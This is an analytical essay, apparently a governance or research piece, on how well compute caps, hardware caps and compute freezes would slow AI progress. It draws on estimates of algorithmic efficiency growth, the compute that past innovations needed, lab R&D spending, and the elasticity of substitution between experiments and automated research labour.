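Let R be the training compute of some reference model, F the cap, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. The largest legal run matches the reference model when F × gᵗ = R, so

years = ln(R / F) / ln(g)

Suppose the reference model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about as much as the largest runs in Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, and the cap is 10^24 FLOP. Developers would then need a 500-fold efficiency gain to match the reference model under the cap.

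| Yearly gain | Source of the figure | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 15.3 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues 2024, pre-training only | 5.7 |
| 3.5 | Whitfill and colleagues | 5.0 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues 2025 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, all training | 2.7 |
| 16 | Scher, median catch-up | 2.2 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted catch-up | 1.5 |

With the average k from the Rosetta Stone paper, a 500-fold gap lowers a developer's capability by about 1.04 points, almost exactly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on that scale. OpenAI made that gain in about two and a half years while its compute was growing. On the same figures, it would take three and a half years with better methods alone.

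Making the cap stricter adds relatively little time, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the gap. Lowering the cap tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP, adds about two years if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and one year if it grows 10-fold.

Automated researchers could shorten all of these times. If they tripled the pace of discovery, efficiency that normally grows 3-fold a year would make three years of gains every year, or 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), and the 5.7 years in the table would shrink to 1.9. At a 10-fold rate, the 2.7 years would shrink to about eleven months.

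However, researchers measured these rates while compute was growing, so the table may overstate how fast a cap would erode. Gains that depend on scale would contribute less once training runs stopped growing. The equation in the Rosetta Stone paper leaves out this dependence on scale, and Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test whether gains are faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

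Growing compute may also have paid for the discoveries themselves. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency settles into a growth rate of

growth of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ is how strongly discovery responds to extra experimental compute and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grew half as fast, efficiency would eventually grow half as fast too, and if experimental compute stopped growing, the growth of efficiency would fall toward zero. A compute freeze would have this effect, but a compute cap need not. The model also assumes that experimental compute is the only input that matters, so that additional researchers, human or automated, contribute nothing. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start.

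A cap might also speed up efficiency gains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which the evaluation organization METR introduced the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, but that developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

### Post-training and longer reasoning

A compute cap limits only the FLOP that its legal definition counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for what to count and that most estimates include only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to decide which models face extra duties. It counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. A vetoed California bill would have treated a fine-tuned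 version of a large model as a new model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A broad definition helps only a little, because post-training methods use very little compute relative to their gains. The article puts those gains at 5-fold for many methods and more than 20-fold for some. A developer could use nearly all its allowance on pre-training and the small remainder on these methods. In the example above, where pre-training efficiency grows 3-fold a year, one method worth 5-fold would cut the wait from 5.7 years to 4.2, and one worth 20-fold would cut it to 2.9. The 10-fold estimate already includes post-training, so this adjustment does not apply to it.

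A compute cap doesn't cover longer reasoning at run time, or having a model try many times and keeping the best answer. In Scher's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, the company's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it after training on 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited the older model but allowed the better one. The newer model produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so part of its advantage probably came from longer reasoning.

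Cost limits this approach in products with many users, where total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Cost matters less for a developer that runs a model on a few valuable problems, such as its own research. A legal measure could try to count inference compute, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers rarely publish the necessary data and that researchers know less about how inference compute relates to capability than they do about training compute. A cap on a developer's hardware would at least limit its total compute for training and inference.

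### Lowering the cap over time

Supporters of compute caps can reply that a government doesn't have to leave the maximum where it started. The European Commission can already raise or lower the threshold in the AI Act without passing a new law, and a government could give a regulator the same power over a cap. To keep the effective compute of the largest legal run constant, the regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the schedule would look like this:

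| Yearly gain | Cut needed each year | Cap after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 67% | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 3.5 | 71% | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| 60 | 98% | 4.6 × 10^18 |

This looks feasible for some years at the lower rates, but at the higher ones the cap soon falls to the size of runs that many organizations can afford. More than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP when the law-journal article appeared, and the cap would fall to that size in about two years at a 3-fold rate and in one year at a 10-fold rate. The regulator would then be supervising far more developers than the handful with frontier models, and eventually the cap would fall below the smallest run that inspectors can monitor.

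The regulator would also have to know how fast efficiency improves. The 80 percent interval in the Epoch AI essay, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, corresponds to yearly cuts in the cap of between 50 and 98 percent. If the regulator assumed 3-fold when the truth was 10-fold, the effective compute of legal runs would still grow 3.3-fold a year, and developers would close the 500-fold gap in 5.2 years, compared with 2.7 under a fixed cap. If it made the opposite mistake, legal models would get worse every year, and developers would press to have the schedule dropped.

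A regulator could adjust the schedule as evidence came in, but the evidence is noisy. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their capability scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. It detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months under realistic conditions, but gave false alarms in an average of 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. The method works only on models with published benchmark scores, so it would miss any that a developer kept for its own research.

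Some newer methods lose their advantage as training runs shrink, so smaller cuts to the cap might be enough. But lowering the cap doesn't affect models that developers have already trained. A model trained legally at 10^24 FLOP could still produce training data for smaller models and do research on better methods, unless the law also restricted those uses.

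## How much computing past algorithmic discoveries needed

A compute cap becomes less effective only while researchers keep finding better methods. Supporters' second premise is that finding these methods also takes computing, so a cap would slow the search as well as the training. One test of this premise is how much computing researchers used to make the discoveries that later models rely on.

### Barnett's catalogue

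*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first empirical attempt to estimate how much computing past algorithmic discoveries needed. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty that limits training runs.

He began with two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because they were among the best open models at their release and their developers had described the training in detail. Both build on earlier models, so he also went through the reports on Llama 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He listed the pre-training methods that the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers had cited them, and added some that had inspired a modification. The resulting list had 36 innovations, including new architectures, ways of filtering text, and ways of splitting a training run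 among many chips.

For each discovery, Barnett estimated two quantities from the original paper. The first is total operations, the sum of the FLOP used to train every model in the paper, including the comparison runs. The second is hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform, in TFLOP/s (trillions per second). The Transformer paper, for example, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP in all, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Their combined capacity was 85 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of what Barnett assumes for a single H100, the chip many developers used around 2024.

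An innovation can need powerful hardware but few total operations. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, and most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently. Testing such a method doesn't require training a whole model, because the result would be identical, but it may require a large cluster for a short time. ZeRO, which divides the data that a training run keeps in memory among many chips, needed hardware with a capacity of 50,000 TFLOP/s but almost no FLOP in total.

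Among the other 27, total operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation.

### Two simulated caps

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have made under each of two caps. The first limited total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on the order of 10^21 FLOP. The second limited hardware to the equivalent of eight H100s. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

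| Innovation | FLOP | Capacity (TFLOP/s) | Under GPT-2's compute? | Within eight H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| Rotary embeddings | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | Yes | Yes |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 50,000 | Yes | No |
| Tensor parallelism (splits each layer among chips) | 7.0 × 10^22 | 64,000 | No | No |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown | No | Unknown |
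| Multi-head latent attention (DeepSeek's memory-saving attention) | 1.56 × 10^23 | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens at once) | 3.85 × 10^23 | Unknown | No | Unknown |

The two caps rule out different innovations. Of the nine that clearly exceeded the cap of eight H100s, seven are techniques for training on many chips at once. A developer restricted to eight chips would have little use for them, so losing them would set it back less than one might expect from the count. If both caps had applied, with the first set at exactly 10^21 FLOP, they would have allowed about a third of the innovations in the catalogue.

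The hardware result is less certain because Barnett found capacity figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those, 13 needed less capacity than eight H100s provide, and one needed the same amount. The missing figures are mostly for innovations that used a lot of compute, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10^22 FLOP. If all 13 innovations without figures had needed more than eight H100s, the share that researchers could still have made would drop from about 60 percent to a little under 40 percent.

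Barnett's caps are also strict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, at least 5,000 times as many as the simulated hardware cap would allow. A cap of 500 H100s would have permitted every innovation with a known capacity figure. The paper's appendix lists the FLOP for each innovation, so readers can repeat the count at other cap levels and separate older innovations from newer ones.

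| Cap on total operations (FLOP) | All 36 | Up to 2021 (15) | 2022–2023 (13) | 2024 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 10^20 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 10^21 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped none of these discoveries. Barnett compares the cap with the total compute of all the runs in a paper, but a compute cap applies to each run separately, so the result is stronger than it looks. If a paper reported a hundred equal runs totaling 10^23 FLOP, each run would have used only 10^21.

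The columns by date are more encouraging for supporters of caps. A limit of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 12 of the 15 innovations up to 2021 but none of the eight from 2024, so "about half" combines an early period in which discoveries needed little compute with a later one in which they needed more. Barnett extrapolates the trend to 2028 and gets a median of 10^24 FLOP for innovations that need a meaningful amount of compute, and a median hardware capacity equal to about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would be only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

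The rise may be due as much to who was doing the research as to the ideas themselves. Six of the eight innovations from 2024 come from Meta's and DeepSeek's own reports and papers on their models, and both companies had large clusters. As Barnett notes, developers tend to cite their own work. An academic group with the same idea might have tested it on far fewer chips, but it might also have failed to convince anyone to use it.

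### What the count leaves out

Barnett counts every innovation once, so the Transformer has the same weight as SentencePiece, a program for cutting text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the measured efficiency gain to two changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which fall on opposite sides of the GPT-2 line. Eight H100s at 30 percent of peak speed could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in under five hours, but would need about 17 months for the Chinchilla experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was worth far more, so weighting the innovations by their value would probably suggest that past discoveries needed even less computing.

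The compute figures in the catalogue also leave out failed attempts. The original papers report experiments that worked, or at least were worth publishing, and researchers may have used much more compute on ideas that failed. Including that compute would probably change the results only moderately, because the figures span more than five orders of magnitude. If every innovation had taken ten times its published FLOP, a cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 14 of the 36 instead of 18. If each had taken a hundred times as much, the cap would have allowed 11. No compute cap, however strict, would have blocked the nine innovations that needed almost no compute.

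Barnett's figures are a lower bound on the computing that researchers used, but the researchers may have needed less than that, since they had no particular reason to economize. Under a strict cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier.

A more serious omission is the later work showing that a method could scale, since Barnett mostly counts only the first paper. Many ideas that work in small runs fail in large ones, so a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run will want a larger test first. Two methods in the catalogue give an idea of how much compute such tests take, because he lists DeepSeek's own tests of them as separate entries. The original work on fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage from the text on either side, took 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's validation took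 another 8.64 × 10^22. For multi-token prediction, the original work took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek's validation took 1.74 × 10^23. In both cases the follow-up used the same order of magnitude of compute as the original.

Similarly, the 2017 Transformer experiments used little compute, but they didn't show that the design would support general-purpose language models. Showing that took later and much larger runs. The need for large runs may not help the case for a compute cap much, though. A developer has to know whether a method works at the size of model it intends to train, so a law that limits that size also limits the largest test the developer needs.

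The catalogue also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Post-training has generally used much less compute than pre-training, so experiments on it may have needed less too, but Barnett warns that this may change as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies' secret methods took more compute to find than the published ones.

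### What laboratories spend on experiments

The accounts of AI companies seem to be evidence that discovery needs more computing than Barnett's figures suggest. The companies devote most of their research computing to work other than final training runs, which would be odd if discovery needed so little.

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which made the actual research expense for 2024 $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost roughly $500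 million, or 10 percent of that total.

Both numbers are uncertain. The documents dated from September 2024 and relied on projections for the rest of the year. The cost of the final runs depends heavily on GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed a training time of 90 to 165 days and an H100 price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The estimate for GPT-4.5 ranges from about $130 million, using all the low values, to about $1.2 billion, using all the high ones. Even the high estimate would be only 24 percent of the total.

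Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed $141 million and $216 million of spending on R&D computing over twelve months. They matched this spending to models released about a quarter later and converted each model's estimated training FLOP into dollars, using assumed chip prices and utilization rates. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Z.ai's filing seems to leave out the chips the company owns, so its true share may be lower.

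Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because followers can copy what the leaders have learned. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for training. Z.ai's share, however, is about the same as OpenAI's. They consider three companies too few to settle the question.

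### Need or abundance

These shares show that companies value experiments, but they are weak evidence of how much a company would still discover with a tenth of the budget. A company divides its budget according to what the last dollar brings in each use. If OpenAI spends nine dollars on exploration for every dollar on final runs, it presumably expects another dollar of exploration to be worth at least as much as another dollar of final training.

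MiniMax and Z.ai, which are smaller and short of chips, also spend most of their R&D computing outside final training runs. This suggests that experiments are necessary, since such companies would presumably cut them first if they weren't. Epoch AI argues that laboratories need a lot of computing to test whether algorithms scale, and that this helps explain why scaling laws, reasoning models and Transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of computing.

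The dollar amounts support the opposite reading. Outside its final training runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, some 40 times MiniMax's $109 million or so. The ratio doesn't measure waste, since OpenAI was leading while MiniMax followed. But a company can evidently keep developing large models on a small fraction of OpenAI's exploration budget. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention despite its shortage of chips, and Epoch AI accepts that scarcity pushes such companies toward risky ideas that save a great deal of compute.

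Barnett also found that the researchers with more hardware used more FLOP. This could be because difficult ideas required large clusters, or because people with large clusters ran bigger experiments. More recent data from OpenAI is ambiguous in the same way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as the company's researchers were getting more computing and more help from coding agents. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Budgets growing that fast would make experiments larger and more numerous even if the ideas did not require it.

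OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey of the company's researchers in which the median respondent would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing to keep frontier coding agents for three months. So the typical researcher there did not consider the last 30 percent indispensable. However, the question was hypothetical and covered only a short period, in which a team could postpone its largest experiments. The result also can't be extended to a 90 percent cut.

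Most of this evidence fits a view between the two extremes. Researchers could have found many important methods with little computing, but large budgets now let companies test more ideas at once and check them at the scale they intend to use. If so, a moderate cut in computing would make discovery slower and less reliable without stopping it. Barnett concludes that only very tight restrictions would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as legal ones.

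### Which limits reach the experiments

Even if experiments need a lot of computing, a compute cap mostly doesn't restrict them, because trial runs are usually smaller than the final run they prepare for. A cap might even leave more computing for experiments. If it forced OpenAI to abandon its final runs and use the chips for research instead, spending on exploration could rise by about 11 percent, based on the 2024 figures. At MiniMax it could rise by 29 percent.

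The exceptions are experiments that are informative only at the scale of a frontier run. Under a compute cap, developers couldn't learn how a method behaves above the cap. If a government later lifted it, developers wouldn't know which of their unused methods worked at the larger scale.

A hardware cap limits the total computing a developer has for all its work. If OpenAI had had to halve its R&D computing in 2024 while keeping its final training runs unchanged, it would have had to cut the rest of its R&D computing by about 55 percent. It could instead have protected its experiments by training smaller final models or by taking chips away from its customers. A hardware cap therefore makes experiments scarcer only if it is tight enough that the developer has nothing less important to give up. A developer can also partly make up for a small cluster by running it for longer, which still produces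 the experiment's result, although the delay matters in a fast-moving field.

A compute freeze would leave a developer's existing chips in place, but its research computing could then grow only by taking chips from other uses. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, and moving all of that computing to research would have raised its R&D computing by 36 percent, once. The effect after that depends on why the computing behind each innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If new ideas need that much more computing to test each year, researchers with a fixed stock of chips could test fewer than a sixth as many after two years. If researchers have used more computing only because they had it, they could go back to smaller experiments, and the freeze would slow them much less.

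## Whether automated researchers can reason in place of running experiments

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could still add many more researchers if they were software that needed less and less compute to run. How much the extra researchers would help depends on how far reasoning can replace experiments.

### Research with two inputs

Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. The one most people use in this debate assumes a constant elasticity of substitution. Let E be experimental compute and L cognitive labour, which is all the thinking that people and AI systems put into research. Both are multiples of today's amounts, and so is the resulting speed of research:

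speed = (w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

At today's mix, one percent more experimental compute speeds up research by w percent. If one input becomes one percent more expensive relative to the other, a company that minimizes its costs shifts the ratio between them by σ percent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^w × L^(1−w).

Suppose that the two inputs have equal weight (w = ½), and that labour grows without limit while experimental compute stays fixed. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks toward zero and leaves

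ceiling = 2^(σ / (1 − σ)) × E

At σ = 0.5, research speed can never exceed twice today's, and at σ = 0.8 the ceiling is 16 times today's. At σ = 1 or above, there is no ceiling. With σ exactly 1, a hundred times the labour makes research ten times faster, and a million times the labour makes it a thousand times faster.

Because E multiplies the whole expression, halving experimental compute halves the ceiling. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1, so a laboratory with unlimited automated researchers and half its present experimental compute would progress no faster than it does now.

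| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling | Speed lost by halving E, today's labour | Speed lost by halving E, 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 32 | None | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 266 | None | 27% | 2% |

With today's labour, halving experimental compute slows research by roughly 30 percent at every value of σ. The value of σ makes a difference only when labour is abundant. A limit on experimental compute would then slow research either greatly or hardly at all, depending on σ, and measuring how much a laboratory loses from a moderate cut today does little to show which.

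The ceilings also depend on the weights. At σ = 0.8, the ceiling falls from 16 to about 5 if experimental compute has a weight of two-thirds, and rises to 81 if the weight is one-third. Cunningham and colleagues show that a cost-minimizing company's spending shares equal these weights, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That would put the weight of compute nearer two-thirds, although the other costs include much besides experiments.

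Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work. Economists account for this by raising the result to a power λ of at most one. With λ = 0.5, a 16-fold ceiling becomes a 4-fold ceiling, and halving experimental compute lowers the ceiling by 29 percent instead of 50 percent.

### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate σ for AI research. They assembled yearly data up to 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023).

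They inferred σ from how the companies responded to prices. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company with σ = 1 would then use ten times as much compute per researcher, and the split of its budget would stay the same. With σ = 0.5 it would use only about three times as much, and with σ = 2 a hundred times as much. In general,

ln(experimental compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

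so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant, to allow for lasting differences in productivity. They also assumed that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025.

This method gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes. If the two are weighted equally, 100 times the labour on the same chips would make research about 35 times faster.

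Their alternative model allows for the possibility that trial runs must grow with the models they are meant to inform. It replaces experimental compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier model:

near-frontier experiments = x × experimental compute / training compute

Here x measures how well researchers extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, x is 1,000.

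With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (or 0.42 with the same allowance). σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra near-frontier experiments would add nothing.

### Why the answer reverses

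Both estimates use data from the same companies and years, and an example with invented numbers shows why they can differ so much. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the frontier training run grows a hundredfold, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much experimental compute per researcher.

If compute is measured in FLOP, its price fell tenfold and the company bought a hundred times as much per researcher, which implies σ = 2. If compute is measured in frontier-sized experiments, its price rose tenfold, because each experiment takes a hundred times as many FLOP and each FLOP costs a tenth as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, despite the large change in price, which implies σ = 0.

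The choice between the two therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu think the baseline has somewhat better data, but they point out that controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate if the baseline were correct.

That test is weaker than it sounds because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental compute. They assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression, and the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company and year. If the true ratio differed from one-third by the same factor throughout, σ would be unaffected. If the ratio changed as the companies grew, both estimates of σ could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu say that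 the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong".

The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. The best pay figures come from financial statements published by DeepMind and OpenAI, which cover only some years. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with figures from job postings and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company was using.

They reran both models in several ways and report similar results each time, but the baseline model's estimates varied more than that suggests. For DeepMind alone, where the pay data are best, the baseline model gave 2.30 and the frontier model gave −0.01. From 2020 onward, the baseline gave 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which does not rule out values below one. A different way of calculating compute prices gave 0.89, which is below one, although the ceiling it implies is more than 300 times today's speed.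 The frontier model's estimates stayed near or below zero throughout.

The later paper on recursive self-improvement that Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and colleagues calls these findings inconclusive. Estimates still range from perfect complements to substitutes, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli's own calculations use 0.61, but that value is for substitution between research tasks, and the model leaves out experimental compute.

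### Which limits a low elasticity supports

In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a σ near zero does not make a compute cap more effective, even though it means that a shortage of experiments limits research speed. If a developer can keep buying chips, it can run more experiments of the largest legal size every year, which eases the shortage. If the cap also cut the largest run to a tenth of its former size, the same chips could run ten times as many experiments at the new maximum size, and the ceiling on research speed would rise tenfold. Some discoveries would be worth less because they were about smaller models, but the developer could not legally train larger ones.

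A cap on a developer's hardware, or a compute freeze, would directly limit experiments, but the developer could still train smaller frontier models to test more ideas at full size.

A compute freeze would limit automated researchers as well as experiments, because both run on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of copies of the automated researcher is inference compute times algorithmic efficiency, divided by the compute each copy needs. Under a freeze, that number could therefore grow only if efficiency improved or the developer moved chips from other work to inference.

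### The case that the bottleneck is weak

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he presents as a rough research note, argues that σ is probably higher than the economic evidence suggests. Sceptics of a rapid acceleration had borrowed an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing, where the inputs are labour and capital. With equal weights, that estimate gives a ceiling of about five times today's speed. The estimates Davidson had heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which give ceilings from 2 to 100 times today's speed.

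He first doubts that we can learn much about AI research from factories. Economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated researchers could change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. He also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. One explanation is that firms cannot make good use of a sudden influx of workers until they reorganize production, and he thinks fast automated researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. This is a good reason to distrust 0.7, but any higher figure would be just as much an extrapolation. Reorganizing research might also require experiments to find out which new ways of working succeed.

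Better researchers might design more informative experiments and stop bad ones early. Economic estimates don't capture this because they measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. With equal weights on labor and compute, a sixfold gain on the same chips requires a σ of at least 0.72.

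Eight guesses are weak evidence, however, and a sceptic can accept that experiments would improve but still expect progress to reach a limit, if a higher one. The gains would run out once researchers had made experiments as efficient as possible, while new ideas would keep getting harder to find.

Smaller experiments are another way around the bottleneck. If automated researchers could predict a large model's behaviour from runs a tenth of the size that human researchers need, x would rise tenfold and so would the number of useful experiments. But nobody knows how well better reasoning would let them predict which methods will fail in large runs. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so their analysis excludes this kind of improvement. To avoid a bottleneck indefinitely, x would have to keep rising, with researchers extrapolating from ever smaller runs.

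Davidson gives more weight to algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Both inputs would then grow on fixed hardware, whereas the sceptical argument depends on one of them staying constant. The sceptic answers that only near-frontier experiments count. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, better algorithms do not increase the number of these experiments, because they raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the frontier run by the same factor.

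Davidson replies that this argument wrongly implies that algorithmic progress should have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. His reply is weaker for a single company than for the world, because a laboratory that multiplied its whole computing budget by a hundred could enlarge its frontier model by the same factor and still run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu's data cannot show whether the leading laboratories did this, because using a fixed one-third ratio means assuming that they did.

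He also points out that AI can improve by several routes, and that developers will use whichever needs the fewest experiments. Improving the software around a model, or collecting better data, may need much less compute than developing new pre-training methods. METR (2026), in an article on measuring how well AI agents optimize training code, similarly says that verifying a pre-training method on a frontier model may take millions of dollars of compute, whereas some gains in post-training and inference are cheap to check.

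Research that needs little compute may yield only limited gains, though. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic. If that code already achieves half of what the chip can do, researchers can at most double its efficiency. A compute limit could therefore barely affect some kinds of research while severely slowing others, and a single σ would describe neither kind well.

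Davidson's final argument starts from the maximum research speed that each value of σ implies. After talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. These correspond to σ below 0.77 and 0.83. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. The reasoning is also close to circular, because he uses a judgment about how fast research could go to choose σ, and then uses σ to predict that speed.

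He concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, so a bottleneck would have little effect early in an acceleration and a large effect later. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 6 times as fast at the low end of his range and 10 times as fast at the high end. With 1,000 times the labour, the figures are 10 and 32, and with 100,000 times, they are 20 and 316.

He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without additional hardware. The range is his personal judgment, not an output of the formula. Someone who thinks such fast growth is unlikely could still expect automated researchers to weaken a compute cap considerably. Whether the improvement loop would keep accelerating also depends on factors other than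 σ, such as how quickly ideas become harder to find.

### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

A direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the ideal evidence, but expensive, and Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials. Random assignment would solve a problem in the company data, where a laboratory with better ideas may both hire more people and buy more chips.

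The size of the difference between budgets matters as much as the randomization. Under the equal-weights formula, a team that lost half its compute would work at 67 percent of its former speed if σ were 0.5, and at 73 percent if σ were 2. Research is so irregular that this gap would be very hard to detect. After a tenfold cut, the speeds would be 18 percent and 43 percent. Giving teams a hundred times the labour on fixed compute would produce a much larger gap, with teams working at 2 times their former speed if σ were 0.5 and 30 times if it were 2.

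No laboratory can give a team a hundred times as many human researchers for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which is cheaper and easy to vary. This would also test the kind of labour in question, although results from a hundred copies of a model with poor research judgment may be weak evidence of what a hundred copies of a better model would achieve.

Their easiest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. The answers would help establish the weights but would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone speeds up research by 33 percent at σ = 0.5, 39 percent at 0.8, 41 percent at 1 and 46 percent at 2. Few managers could estimate their teams' progress that precisely. For a hundredfold increase, the answers would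 differ more across values of σ, but managers would have no experience to base them on.

A separate experiment could measure x. Researchers would test new methods in small runs, predict which would still help at a hundred or a thousand times the compute, and then check the predictions. If automated researchers predicted much better than people, that would support Davidson's argument about smaller experiments. But the check has to be run at the larger scale, and for frontier models only a few companies could afford that.

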